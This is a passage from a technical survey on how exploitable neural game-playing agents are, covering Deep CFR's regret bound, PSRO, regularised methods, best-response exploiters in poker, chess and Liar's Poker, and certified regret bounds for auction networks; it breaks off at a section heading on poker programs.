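*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) proved a theorem of this form. Its algorithm, Deep CFR, makes $K$ partial passes through the game tree for one player in each iteration. It tries every action at that player's decisions, but samples only one at the opponent's decisions and chance events. Each pass yields noisy estimates of how much better every action is than the current policy, and the algorithm stores these in a memory. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual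 Regret Minimization* (2025) points out that this sampling relies on a perfect simulator of the game.

Deep CFR then trains a value network from scratch to predict the average of the stored estimates in each situation. Regret matching on the network's outputs gives the policy for the next iteration. The network can predict averages instead of accumulated regrets because regret matching depends only on the ratios between actions. This helps because accumulated regrets can differ by many orders of magnitude between situations and, as *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes, networks learn such values poorly. After the last iteration, Deep CFR trains a separate policy network to imitate the average policy.

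The theorem concerns the regret of the policies that come from the value networks. With probability at least $1-\rho$, player $p$'s average regret satisfies

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T}\le\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\Big)\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_p|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}+4\,|\mathcal I_p|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs in the game, $|\mathcal I_p|$ is the number of situations in which the player acts, and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions in any of them. In every iteration, the network's mean squared error on the stored samples may exceed the lowest error that any function could achieve by at most $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$.

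The error term appears to contain a mistake. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 raises regret 100-fold but raises the term 1,000-fold, because $\Delta$ rises 100-fold and the squared error 10,000-fold. Near the end of the proof, Brown and colleagues replace a squared error with an unsquared one. Keeping the square changes $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ in the term. The floor remains, but halving it then takes a 16-fold reduction in excess loss instead of a fourfold one.

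Flop hold'em, the main test game, is limit poker cut down to two betting rounds. It has over $10^9$ situations, with at most three actions in each. If payoffs are scaled so that their range is 1, average regret can't exceed 1 whatever the player does, so a bound on it is useful only if it is below 1. With $|\mathcal I_p|=10^9$, the error term as printed drops below 1 only if $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ is below about $2\times10^{-20}$, and the $1/\sqrt T$ term does so only after about $3\times10^{18}$ iterations. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on the exploitability of the policy that Brown and colleagues trained. This is no reason to distrust the algorithm, because tabular CFR has the same factor of $|\mathcal I_p|$ in its bound and converges far faster than the bound guarantees.

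It would also be hard to put the real $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ into the bound. The proof assumes that the memory never fills up, and Brown and colleagues say that they don't formally handle a full memory. The experiments capped each memory at 40 million entries and kept a random subset of the samples. Even on the remaining samples, the training loss differs from the error in the theorem because it includes noise that no function could predict. The best possible function on a finite memory gives each situation the mean of its own samples. If a situation occurs only once, that function repeats the one noisy sample, so a network that sensibly smooths over similar situations looks worse than one that memorises. A smaller mismatch is that the experiments gave later iterations more weight, which sped up convergence, but the paper has no bound for that version.

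The experimental results are consistent with the form of the bound. Deep CFR converged more slowly with fewer passes per iteration, but it reached the same exploitability. Reducing the training steps per network left the speed of convergence unchanged and raised the final exploitability, as one would expect if training error limits how low exploitability can go. Larger networks lowered the final exploitability up to a point. When Brown and colleagues kept only the most recent samples in memory, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full.

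Brown and colleagues' best Deep CFR policy had an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, summed over the two players. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an earlier network method, reached 47. The result is impressive for a network with 98,948 parameters covering more than a billion situations, but the 37 comes from measuring the policy, not from the theorem. In full limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues reported only matches against other programs. Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game and lost by 11 to a tabular solution of a simplified game with 330 million groups of situations.

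### Fitting an average into one network

The theorem covers the average of the policies played during training, which still has to be stored. This average weights each policy's action probabilities in a situation by how likely the player is to reach that situation under that policy. Suppose a player reaches a room with probability 0.9 in one iteration and plays U there, and reaches it with probability 0.1 in another iteration and plays D. If the player draws one of these two policies at random for each game, it plays U in 90% of the games in which it reaches the room, whereas a plain average of the action probabilities would give 50%. Deep CFR samples situations so that its policy network learns the right weights, but the network's fitting error adds to any error the theorem accounts for.

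If each player's policy network earns within δ of the true average policy against every opponent, approximation error raises NashConv by at most 2δ. As with the imitating networks in the previous section, it is difficult to stay within δ against every opponent, and a low average training loss doesn't ensure it.

Single Deep CFR does without the policy network. It keeps the value networks from all iterations on disk, draws one at the start of each game and uses its policy throughout. *DREAM* (2020) describes this as eliminating the policy network's approximation error, with the use of disk space as a minor drawback. The method does not remove the value networks' errors.

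### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a neural version of double oracle, also end with a mixture of whole policies. Double oracle starts with a small pool of policies for each player and finds an equilibrium mixture for the one-shot game of choosing a policy from the pool. It then computes each player's best response to the opponent's mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. If neither best response earns more than the current mixtures do, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. A finite game has a finite number of deterministic policies, so the process has to stop. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock gains paper, then scissors, and the equilibrium over all three is the uniform mixture.

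The proof needs exact best responses, but PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train approximate ones. Suppose that, in rock-paper-scissors, training never discovers scissors. The algorithm stops with both players always playing paper. The found gap is 0 because no trained response beats paper, but the full gap is 1 because scissors does. In general, if the trained responses gain at most η and fall short of exact best responses by at most δ, the full gap is at most η + δ. Training gives an estimate of η but no upper bound on δ.

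Convergence can also be slow. Rudolph and colleagues note that double oracle can need a great many iterations, citing exponential lower bounds by Zhang and Sandholm, and each iteration of PSRO is an entire reinforcement learning problem. According to their survey of earlier evaluations, the original PSRO paper measured exact exploitability only in Leduc poker, which is small enough to solve with a tabular method.

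### Guarantees for the last policy

Fictitious play (in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average so far), double oracle and CFR all need an average or mixture of policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the latest weights, so a guarantee that the current policy approaches equilibrium, called a last-iterate guarantee, would be much more convenient. Plain policy-gradient self-play doesn't generally have one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent favours rock drifts towards paper, the opponent then drifts towards scissors, and the two can cycle indefinitely.

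Regularisation damps the chase by charging each player for moving away from a reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced, picks the next policy in each situation as

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, $\rho$ is the reference policy and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The α term pulls the policy towards the reference, and the η term limits how far it moves in one step. Sokota and colleagues showed that, with a uniform reference, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but keep some randomness.

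This solution is an equilibrium of the regularised game, which includes the penalty, so it can still be exploitable in the original game even without a network. In a one-shot game with $n$ actions and a uniform reference policy, the penalty lies between 0 and $\alpha\ln n$. A player who can't gain in the regularised game can therefore gain at most $\alpha\ln n$ in the original one, which is about 0.11 for three actions and $\alpha = 0.1$. One way to remove this remaining exploitability is to lower $\alpha$ during training. Regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, instead moves the reference policy to the solution it has just found and solves again.

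The update above can choose any distribution in each situation independently. Training a network instead takes a few gradient steps on weights that all situations share, and the convergence proofs don't cover that. DeepNash played Stratego at the level of human experts, but the game is so large that its evaluation was limited to matches and approximate measurements. Neither these results nor the theorems put an upper bound on its exploitability.

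Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, studied an algorithm closer to those used in practice. They proved that a policy-gradient method in self-play converges to a regularised equilibrium in the best-iterate sense. This means that some policy produced during training comes close to the equilibrium, but using the result requires finding out which one. Fan and Farina summarise this line of work as convergence in time polynomial in the number of states. Even Abrupt Dark Hex on a 3×3 board has 29 billion states. Fan and Farina add that, with nonlinear function approximation, no general convergence theorem exists for their own method or for the standard methods it builds on.

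Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the regularised approach to language models. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a learned preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. Munos and colleagues proved that the last iterate converges to a regularised equilibrium when policies are tabular. They then used a gradient-based version to fine-tune a language model to summarise text, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

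### Theorems that start from function approximation

Other theoretical work includes function approximation from the start, and studies how many games a learner must play, or how much recorded play it needs, to find an approximate equilibrium of a Markov game (a game that moves between states). These results can cover very general function classes, but they require assumptions about the class. It typically has to contain the true value functions, or close approximations to them. It often also has to be complete, meaning that computing values one step back from any function in the class gives another function in the class. Finally, it must be simple enough, by some statistical measure, for a limited sample to be informative.

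Many of the algorithms also require solving an optimisation problem exactly over the whole class, which gradient descent on a deep network doesn't guarantee. Learning from recorded play requires data that cover the relevant deviations, and a claim about the full gap also requires something like strategy completeness. The theorems therefore cover function approximation only under conditions that are very hard to check for a particular network in a particular large game.

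### Does having a theorem predict low exploitability?

If the tabular theorems were a good guide, network methods derived from fictitious play, double oracle or CFR should be less exploitable than generic policy-gradient methods. Rudolph and colleagues tested this by computing exact exploitability in five games: Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

The study compared seven algorithms. The four specialised methods were NFSP (representing fictitious play), PSRO (double oracle), ESCHER (CFR) and regularised Nash dynamics. The three generic ones were magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a standard general-purpose algorithm) and the related phasic policy gradient. For every pairing of game and algorithm, the study tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for 10 million steps per run. It then ran the best five settings again with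 ten fresh seeds each, so that a lucky tuning run couldn't decide the result. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones, which performed about equally well. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in most, although it found exact equilibria on some seeds in classical Dark Hex. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics matched the generic methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

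I think the comparison is strong evidence that an algorithm's tabular origins don't predict much about its performance at this budget, and weaker evidence about which algorithm is best. Rudolph and colleagues point out that four of the games are rather alike, that they tested one representative of each family when dozens of variants exist, and that all the algorithms seemed to be still improving at 10 million steps. I would add that the generic methods had a head start. Most settings began from each implementation's defaults, but the three generic methods took their starting value for the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, from the paper on magnetic mirror descent. That paper's experiments with the algorithm included two of the same five games.

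The entropy bonus mattered a lot. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Earlier reports that PPO fails in such games may therefore be partly due to a badly chosen coefficient. The result also loosely supports the theory. An entropy bonus acts much like the pull towards a uniform reference policy in magnetic mirror descent, and the analysis of regularised games explains why that pull should help, although its proof doesn't extend to PPO with a network.

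The better-founded methods did worse partly because the theorems are stated in terms of iterations, and an iteration takes far more training in some methods than in others. NFSP and PSRO have to learn best responses repeatedly, and 10 million steps aren't enough to learn many. Fictitious play is slow even with exact best responses. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, after 512 iterations with a table, it was still about 800 times as exploitable as a modern variant of CFR. CFR needs few iterations, but its direct adaptation to learning from sampled games gives very noisy training signals. ESCHER avoids the noise by collecting data with a uniformly random policy, which may rarely reach the positions that matter.

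The generic methods were not close to equilibrium either. Rudolph and colleagues measured approximate exploitabilities for their implementation of magnetic mirror descent of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The tabular variant of CFR reached about 0.001 or less in both games.

### Two results from May 2026

Fan and Farina found that one reason PPO learns slowly in these games is noise in its advantage estimates. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average. PPO estimates this from what happened later in the game, so the estimate includes the luck of later random choices. In a single-player task the noise fades, since a good policy usually becomes almost deterministic, but at an equilibrium of a game with hidden information, players often have to keep randomising, so the noise stays.

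Matching pennies is a simple example of this. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and player 2 picks heads or tails with equal probability. Both of player 1's actions have an advantage of 0, but the standard estimate is +1 or −1 each time, even when it is calculated from the true value of every position. Fan and Farina's estimator uses a learned value for each action, including the one player 2 took, and averages over what player 2 might have done. With exact values, it returns 0 every time. They prove that it has a smaller error than the standard estimator if the learned values are accurate enough and later choices affect the payoff.

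With this estimator, PPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned baselines in three games, with five seeds per result and about 5% more computation. A 15% reduction would lower an exploitability of 0.20 to 0.17, which is useful but still far from zero. The theorem is about the accuracy of a training signal, which helps explain the lower exploitability, but the reduction itself is an empirical finding.

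Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, found that training can converge to the wrong equilibrium when some games start from positions in recorded play. They start games this way because self-play may never reach the interesting positions in a long game. The method helped a great deal in versions of Kuhn poker and the card game Goofspiel where players had to navigate a grid to carry out each action. But when information is hidden, a player has to infer what the opponent probably did, and starting from recorded positions changes which inference is correct.

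Their counterexample has two actions, a and b. Player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's choice, and player 1 receives:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | −10 |

In equilibrium both players choose a with probability 11/13, or about 85%. If the recordings come from players who chose at random, and every training game starts from a recorded position, then half of those positions are the start of the game and the other half come after player 1's move, with a and b equally common. Even if player 1 always plays a when it gets to choose, player 2 faces a only 75% of the time. That is too rare for a to be player 2's best reply, so player 2 always plays b, and player 1's best reply is always a. This is an equilibrium of the training game. In the real game, player 2 could gain 2 by switching to a, so the exploitability is 1 when averaged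 over the players. In the experiment, exploitability settled above 0.7.

Lanier and colleagues saw little sign of such a bias in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel, so it may often be small. To remedy it, they start only some of the games from recordings and add a flag to each player's observations that shows which kind of game it is in. They prove that the policy for ordinary games is then an equilibrium of the original game, provided that the two kinds of game have separate parameters, as they do in a table. Their network instead shares weights between the two, so that what it learns from recorded positions can carry over to ordinary games. The flag still lowered exploitability in the counterexample, but the proof doesn't guarantee this result for the network.

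## How is the gain from deviating measured, and when can it be bounded from above?

If no theorem limits how exploitable a trained network is, researchers have to measure it by looking for the best deviation against the finished policy. A program can compute that deviation exactly in a small game, which gives the full gain from deviating. In a large game, it can usually only search for a good deviation, and the gain it finds is a lower bound on the full gain.

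### Exact best responses

A small card game shows how the exact computation works. Player 2 receives a strong or a weak card with equal probability, then bets or checks. After a check, the players compare cards for a stake of 1, and player 1 beats the weak card but loses to the strong one. After a bet, player 1 can fold and lose 1, or call and compare cards for a stake of 2. Suppose player 2 always bets with a strong card and half the time with a weak one.

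Player 1 can't see the card, so it must choose whichever response to a bet has the higher average payoff. Player 2 bets with a strong card in half of all games and with a weak card in a quarter. Calling therefore contributes $0.5\times(-2)+0.25\times2=-0.5$ to player 1's average payoff, while folding contributes $0.75\times(-1)=-0.75$, so the best response is to call. In the remaining quarter of games player 2 checks with a weak card, which contributes 0.25, so the best response earns −0.25 in total. In equilibrium, player 2 would bet with only a third of its weak cards and hold player 1 to −1/3. The difference, 1/12, is the exploitability of player 2's policy.

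In a longer game, the program works backwards from the final positions. At each of the exploiter's information sets, the situations it can tell apart, the program keeps the action with the highest total. At the opponent's decisions and chance events, it adds up the values of the branches. One pass through the game covers every possible deviation. Leduc poker has only 288 information sets, but Bowling and colleagues count more than $10^{86}$ deterministic policies in it. Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response to a tabular policy in Leduc takes 30 microseconds.

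But that pass has to visit every state of the game, and limit hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ of them. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, estimated that this would take ten years at three billion states per second. Their method computes an exact best response in 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

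The largest speedup came from going through a smaller tree that contains only what both players can see. At any point in the betting, each player may hold one of up to 1,326 hands. The opponent can't see the exploiter's hand, so the opponent's action probabilities are the same whatever the exploiter holds, but the conventional method looks them up again for each possible hand. Looking them up once made the computation roughly 110 times faster, by their estimate. Ranking the hands in order, instead of comparing every pair, made the final positions 7.7 times faster to evaluate. Treating equivalent suits as one made the tree 21.5 times smaller.

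Some of these savings may not carry over to a network. Merging suits is only valid if the policy plays equivalent hands identically, which a network does only if its designers arrange it. The policy also has to answer quickly. Bowling and colleagues could not give an exploitability for PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003, because it acts too slowly for the calculation. For a network that evaluates a million situations per second, the $1.38\times10^{13}$ merged situations of limit hold'em would take about 160 days on one machine, which is slow but possible. No speed-up of this kind would make the calculation feasible for no-limit hold'em, which has $10^{160}$ decision points.

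### Exploiters that search or learn

If all players but one keep their policies fixed, those policies become part of the environment, and the remaining player faces a single-agent problem. Any search method or reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore serve as an exploiter. The average payoff of the policy it finds, measured in fresh games, estimates what that deviation earns. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the exploiters' average payoffs in the two seats is a lower bound on NashConv, apart from sampling error. Computing this bound does not require the value of the game, because the two players' payoffs under the current profile cancel.

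Poker researchers already had such a method, local best response, which Lisý and Bowling introduced in 2016. At each decision, it uses the opponent's known policy to work out how likely each hidden hand is. It then looks a short way ahead and estimates the rest of the game by assuming that the opponent will just call from then on. In the card game above, the probability that player 2 has the weak card after a bet is 1/3. Calling then loses 2/3 on average and folding loses 1, so local best response calls. In larger games its estimates can be wrong, but its actual winnings are still a valid lower bound.

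Timbers and colleagues point out that local best response sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet. Extra options can't make a true best response worse, but they can make local best response worse because its rule of thumb may give them the wrong value. So widening the deviation class can reduce the found gap, even though it never reduces the in-class gap.

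Their own method, approximate best response, replaces the rule of thumb with a trained network. At each decision, the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples the opponent's hidden information from the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and the play so far.
2. It searches forward from there until it reaches the end of the game or a new position, which the network evaluates.
3. It repeats these steps, 800 times per decision in the card-game experiments, and averages the results for each action.
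4. It chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

The network learns to predict the search's choices and the outcome of the game, which improves later searches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned in much the same way, but it played against itself, while here the opponent stays fixed. The sampling step is needed because a search that used the opponent's real cards would produce deviations that no player could carry out without seeing those cards. Sampling also limits the method to games in which the list of possible hidden states is short enough to store.

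Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, use learned exploiters to train policies in games with continuous actions. In one version, a network takes the current policies as input and outputs a response for each player. In the other, each player has an ensemble of ten candidate responses. The exploiters are trained to increase the gain from deviating, while the players' policy profile is trained to reduce it. This worked better than earlier methods in their experiments, but the same exploiters would be a poor choice for the final measurement. Because the profile was trained against them, any remaining weakness is likely to be one that they miss.

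### How much of the true gap do exploiters find?

Timbers and colleagues calibrated their exploiter in games small enough to compute NashConv exactly. In Leduc poker, it recovered 86% of the true NashConv for a uniformly random policy (the 4.07 out of 4.74 mentioned earlier) and 93% for a trained agent. In Liar's Dice, it recovered 94% and 97%, respectively. With a table instead of a network, the exploiter recovered more than 99% against the random policy in Leduc poker, so much of the shortfall there came from the exploiter's own function approximation.

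They also used a version of no-limit hold'em with four actions and $4.42\times10^{13}$ information sets. The game is too large for routine exact computation of exploitability, but some very simple policies can be worked out by hand. The figures are in big blinds per game.

| Fixed policy | True NashConv | Found by local best response | Found by approximate best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
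| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Uniformly random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each method missed about a third of the gap for a policy that the other exploited almost fully. Local best response did well against the policy that always calls because its rule of thumb exactly describes that opponent. Beating the random policy requires planning several steps ahead, and local best response doesn't plan that far. It therefore makes sense to try several very different exploiters and report the largest gain, after checking it in fresh games.

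These percentages can't be used to estimate a strong policy's full gap from the part an exploiter finds, because the policies in the tests were very weak. Even the trained agents in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice were slightly more exploitable than random play. An exploiter can gain against such policies in many ways and gets plenty of feedback. An exploiter that finds 86% of a gap of 4.74 may find none of a gap of 0.05.

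Approximate best response is also slow. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact computation. Timbers and colleagues recommend it only where the exact computation isn't feasible.

### A failed search in chess

To test the method in a large game, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero on chess and ran the exploiter against versions of the agent from several stages of training. The exploiter beat the agent trained for 50,000 minibatches (each a batch of positions used for one update). It failed against every version trained for 100,000 minibatches or more, and additional runs gave similar results.

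Timbers and colleagues attribute the exploiter's failure to a lack of learning signal, which means it isn't evidence that the agent became unexploitable somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 minibatches. The exploiter started from random weights and never won against a competent opponent. Every game gave the same result, so it couldn't learn which moves were better. They suggest starting the exploiter from a network trained on the agent's games against itself, so that it already plays reasonable chess.

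The agent's limited strength supports this explanation. Even with search, it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, and without search it could not beat level 0. Such a player very probably has losing lines, and an ordinary chess engine would have been a much better exploiter.

An exploiter may therefore fail because its search is weak, rather than because the policy is hard to exploit. The failure is better evidence about the policy if the exploiter has already beaten policies of similar strength, such as ones with a deliberately planted weakness, and not just weak opponents.

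### The Liar's Poker study

The same ambiguity affects experiments in which the exploiter succeeds but wins less as training goes on. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, an agent trained to play Liar's Poker through regularised Nash dynamics. Each player holds hidden digits and bids on how often some digit appears across all hands. When all the others challenge a bid, the bidder can either end the round or bid once more. At the end, the bidder wins 1 from each other player if the bid was correct and pays 1 to each if it wasn't. Most of the exploitability experiments used three players with three digits each.

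Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each of the three seats. Each exploiter was a small Q-network trained for a million steps against two fixed copies of Solly. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but about 0.25 against much later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Copies of Solly earn 0 on average over the seats when they play each other, so the exploiters' earnings are also their average gains from deviating.

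The drop from 1.0 to 0.25 could mean that Solly became less exploitable, or that its remaining weaknesses became harder for a small Q-network to find. Dewey and colleagues call their measurement a lower bound and note that an optimal exploiter might do better. They also tried bigger batches and hidden layers four times as large, which didn't raise the exploiter's score. This makes it less likely that the exploiter's network was too small, but the larger exploiter used the same learning algorithm, so it could miss the same weaknesses.

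The measurement does show that even the later versions were exploitable. In the two-player version of the game, the exploiter won 0.12 per hand over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.03. Elite human players won 0.04 per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.10. A 100-hand match was too short to reliably reveal an edge of 0.12, so the trained exploiter was the more informative opponent.

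### Why exploitability says little in chess

In poker, exploitability distinguishes large weaknesses from small ones. In a game without chance or hidden information, it can't do this for deterministic agents. If any sequence of moves beats such an agent, a best response plays it every time and always wins. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and perfect play leads to a draw. A grandmaster-level program with one losing line then has a shortfall of 0.5, the same as a program that always resigns.

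Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed complementing exploitability with a measure of the effort needed to beat an agent, such as how much training the exploiter needs. In Go, their exploiter eventually succeeded at every search setting, but it took significantly longer when the agent searched more positions before each move. The final win rate alone would not have shown this difference.

Effort has its own problems as a measure. It depends on the exploiter's algorithm and starting point, and in the chess experiment it would have been infinite for reasons that had little to do with the agent. It also measures how hard it is to find a weakness, which may be far harder than using it. Once somebody has found a winning line against a deterministic agent, anyone can replay it. Effort gives some indication of how soon an attack is likely to appear, but it doesn't limit the loss when one does.

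### What "solved" means in limit hold'em

To show that no deviation gains more than ε, a method must account for every possible deviation, including untested ones. Bowling and colleagues did this for limit hold'em in 2015, using the exact best-response computation of Johanson and colleagues.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved if its value is known, and weakly solved if there is also a policy for each player that secures that value from the start of the game. It is strongly solved if there are policies that do this from every legal position. They call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved" because the exploitability of their policies is below a thousandth of a big blind per game, the threshold described earlier, which a lifetime of play could not reliably detect. The threshold follows from a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds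 per game and a lifetime of about 61 million games. After that many games, an opponent with a true edge of this size would have about a 1 in 20 chance of not being ahead.

The exploitability that Bowling and colleagues report, 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, is an average over the two seats. The dealer's policy secures at least 87.7 thousandths per game, and the other player's policy holds the dealer to at most 89.7. The difference of about 2 thousandths is the NashConv, so neither player can gain more than that by deviating. This bound comes from computing best responses, so it doesn't rely on the training algorithm and would be valid for a policy from any source, including a network. In fact, Bowling and colleagues used the policy from the last iteration because they had seen that its exploitability regularly converges to zero, and they discarded the average policy after measuring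 that it was more exploitable.

The threshold depends on the game and on how people use the policy. Poker involves a lot of luck, which hides small edges. In a game with less luck, an opponent would detect an edge of a thousandth much sooner. A program with a million simultaneous opponents would play a human lifetime's worth of games after about 61 games with each. The bound on the average loss per game would still hold, but the losses could become noticeable.

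### Certified bounds for auction networks

Researchers in auction design have obtained upper bounds by analysing the network itself. The network runs the auction, and bidders try to exploit it by misreporting what the items are worth to them. An auction is strategyproof if no bidder can ever gain by misreporting. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 and faces a rival bid of 0.5 gains nothing by bidding 0.8, but gains almost 0.3 by bidding just above 0.5. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, misreporting doesn't help. Researchers call the gain from the best misreport "regret". It is the gain from a best response when the current policy is to bid truthfully.

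RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a network that takes all bids as input and outputs who gets which item and what each bidder pays. During training, gradient ascent adjusts each bidder's bid to look for a profitable lie, and the network learns to increase revenue while keeping the gains from lying small. But gradient ascent can stop at a bid that is only locally best, so the measured regret may be smaller than the largest gain a bidder could get by lying.

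Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, computed the largest gain exactly by translating the network into an integer program. If the input $\hat x$ of a ReLU unit lies between known limits $l<0$ and $u>0$, one can describe its output $x=\max(\hat x,0)$ by a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

$$x\ge0,\qquad x\ge\hat x,\qquad x\le u\delta,\qquad x\le\hat x-l(1-\delta).$$

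If $\delta=1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $x=\hat x$. If $\delta=0$, the first and third force $x=0$. Once every unit is described this way, a solver can maximise a bidder's payoff over all possible bids. It repeatedly splits the problem by fixing some $\delta$ to 0 or 1, and computes an upper bound on the payoff in each part. If that bound is below the payoff of a bid already found, the solver can discard the whole part without trying the bids in it, which gradient ascent can't do.

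The original RegretNet doesn't fit into such a program. Curry and colleagues therefore replaced the softmax function, which divides up the items, with a similar function made of linear pieces, and simplified the function that sets payments. In RegretNet, the payment is a fraction of the bidder's reported value for what it wins, so truthful bidders never pay more than their winnings are worth to them. Computing this payment requires multiplying two variables, which makes the program harder to solve. Some of their networks kept this rule, while others dropped it and only discouraged overcharging during training.

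The tests used auctions of two items with one or two bidders, who valued each item between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent with 1,000 steps found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret, depending on the network. In one network with two bidders, the average regret for one of them was 0.006 according to gradient ascent and 0.011 according to the integer program. Both amounts are small compared with the seller's revenue of about 0.88 per auction, but gradient ascent missed almost half of the gain. Training against gradient ascent may have contributed to this, because such training removes the profitable lies that gradient ascent can find and leaves the others.

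Each certificate applies to one set of true valuations. To make a claim about the whole auction, Curry and colleagues average over randomly drawn valuations, which reintroduces sampling error. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) point out in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* that Duetting and colleagues had already derived a statistical bound for such averages, but that it assumes the regret at each sampled set of valuations is known exactly. The integer program supplies those regret values. The average regret can still be small if a few rare sets of valuations allow large gains.

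Each unit whose input can be either positive or negative makes certification harder, because it adds a variable $\delta$ and in the worst case doubles the number of parts to examine. Curry and colleagues reduced the number of such units by training them to stay on one side of zero. For one bidder and the original payment rule, this cut the average time per certificate from 26 seconds to 7. Dropping the payment rule as well cut it to 0.03 seconds, but removed the guarantee against overcharging. Their largest auctions had three bidders and three items.

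A later paper, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), verified whole auctions of a single item. Roger Myerson showed that if a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning such an auction, there are payments that make it strategyproof. The paper therefore discards the payment network after training and checks only that the network allocating the item meets this condition. All its RegretNet auctions passed as fully strategyproof. But verifying a group of ten auctions took 21 to 100 minutes, even though the network had only two hidden layers of 50 units, while networks for large games have many thousands or millions of units.

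### Bounds for auctions with several stages

Pieroth and colleagues study games with fixed rules in which the bidders are networks. In a sequential auction, for example, a bidder needs a bid for every possible value of the items and every way the earlier rounds could have gone. Pieroth and colleagues train the networks with policy-gradient methods in self-play, then use a separate algorithm to check whether the result is an approximate equilibrium. They note that Timbers and colleagues' method can't check this, because it only gives a lower bound on the gain from deviating.

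The verifier divides the continuous range of values and bids into a grid and estimates payoffs by simulating the whole game many times. Its error provably shrinks with a finer grid and more simulations if the strategies are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

When payoffs vary smoothly with the action, a finite number of tests can also bound the gain from untested deviations. Suppose that a bidder's expected payoff changes by at most 2 for each unit change in its bid, and that the verifier tests bids 0.01 apart. Every other bid in the range is within 0.005 of a tested one, so it can earn at most 0.01 more than that bid. If no tested bid gains more than 0.03, then no bid in the range gains more than 0.04, apart from sampling error. A trained exploiter's failure to find a profitable deviation gives no such bound on the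 deviations it didn't try.

The proof is harder when there are several stages, because a small change in a first-round bid can greatly change what everyone does later. The assumption is also useful only if its constant is small enough. A standard network with finite weights is Lipschitz continuous, but a small change in its input may still change its output greatly, in which case the grid has to be extremely fine. Stating an ε for a particular grid requires a value for the constant and a bound on the sampling error, not just a proof that the error eventually shrinks.

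The size of the grid limits the method to short games. With 64 possible values and 64 possible bids at each stage, one stage has 4,096 combinations, two stages have about 17 million sequences, and three have about 69 billion. Pieroth and colleagues also cite a proof by Cai and Papadimitriou that verifying even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard in general for auctions of this kind, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. They argue that verification remains feasible for most games economists study, because these have few stages and simple actions. That argument doesn't extend to a game like Stratego, in which players make hundreds of decisions.

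## How exploitable were strong trained agents when someone looked?

Nobody can check every deviation in no-limit poker or Go, so researchers have learned about the weaknesses of strong programs mostly by trying to beat them. In several cases, they found very large weaknesses in programs that did well against all their usual opponents.

### Poker programs that solved a smaller game

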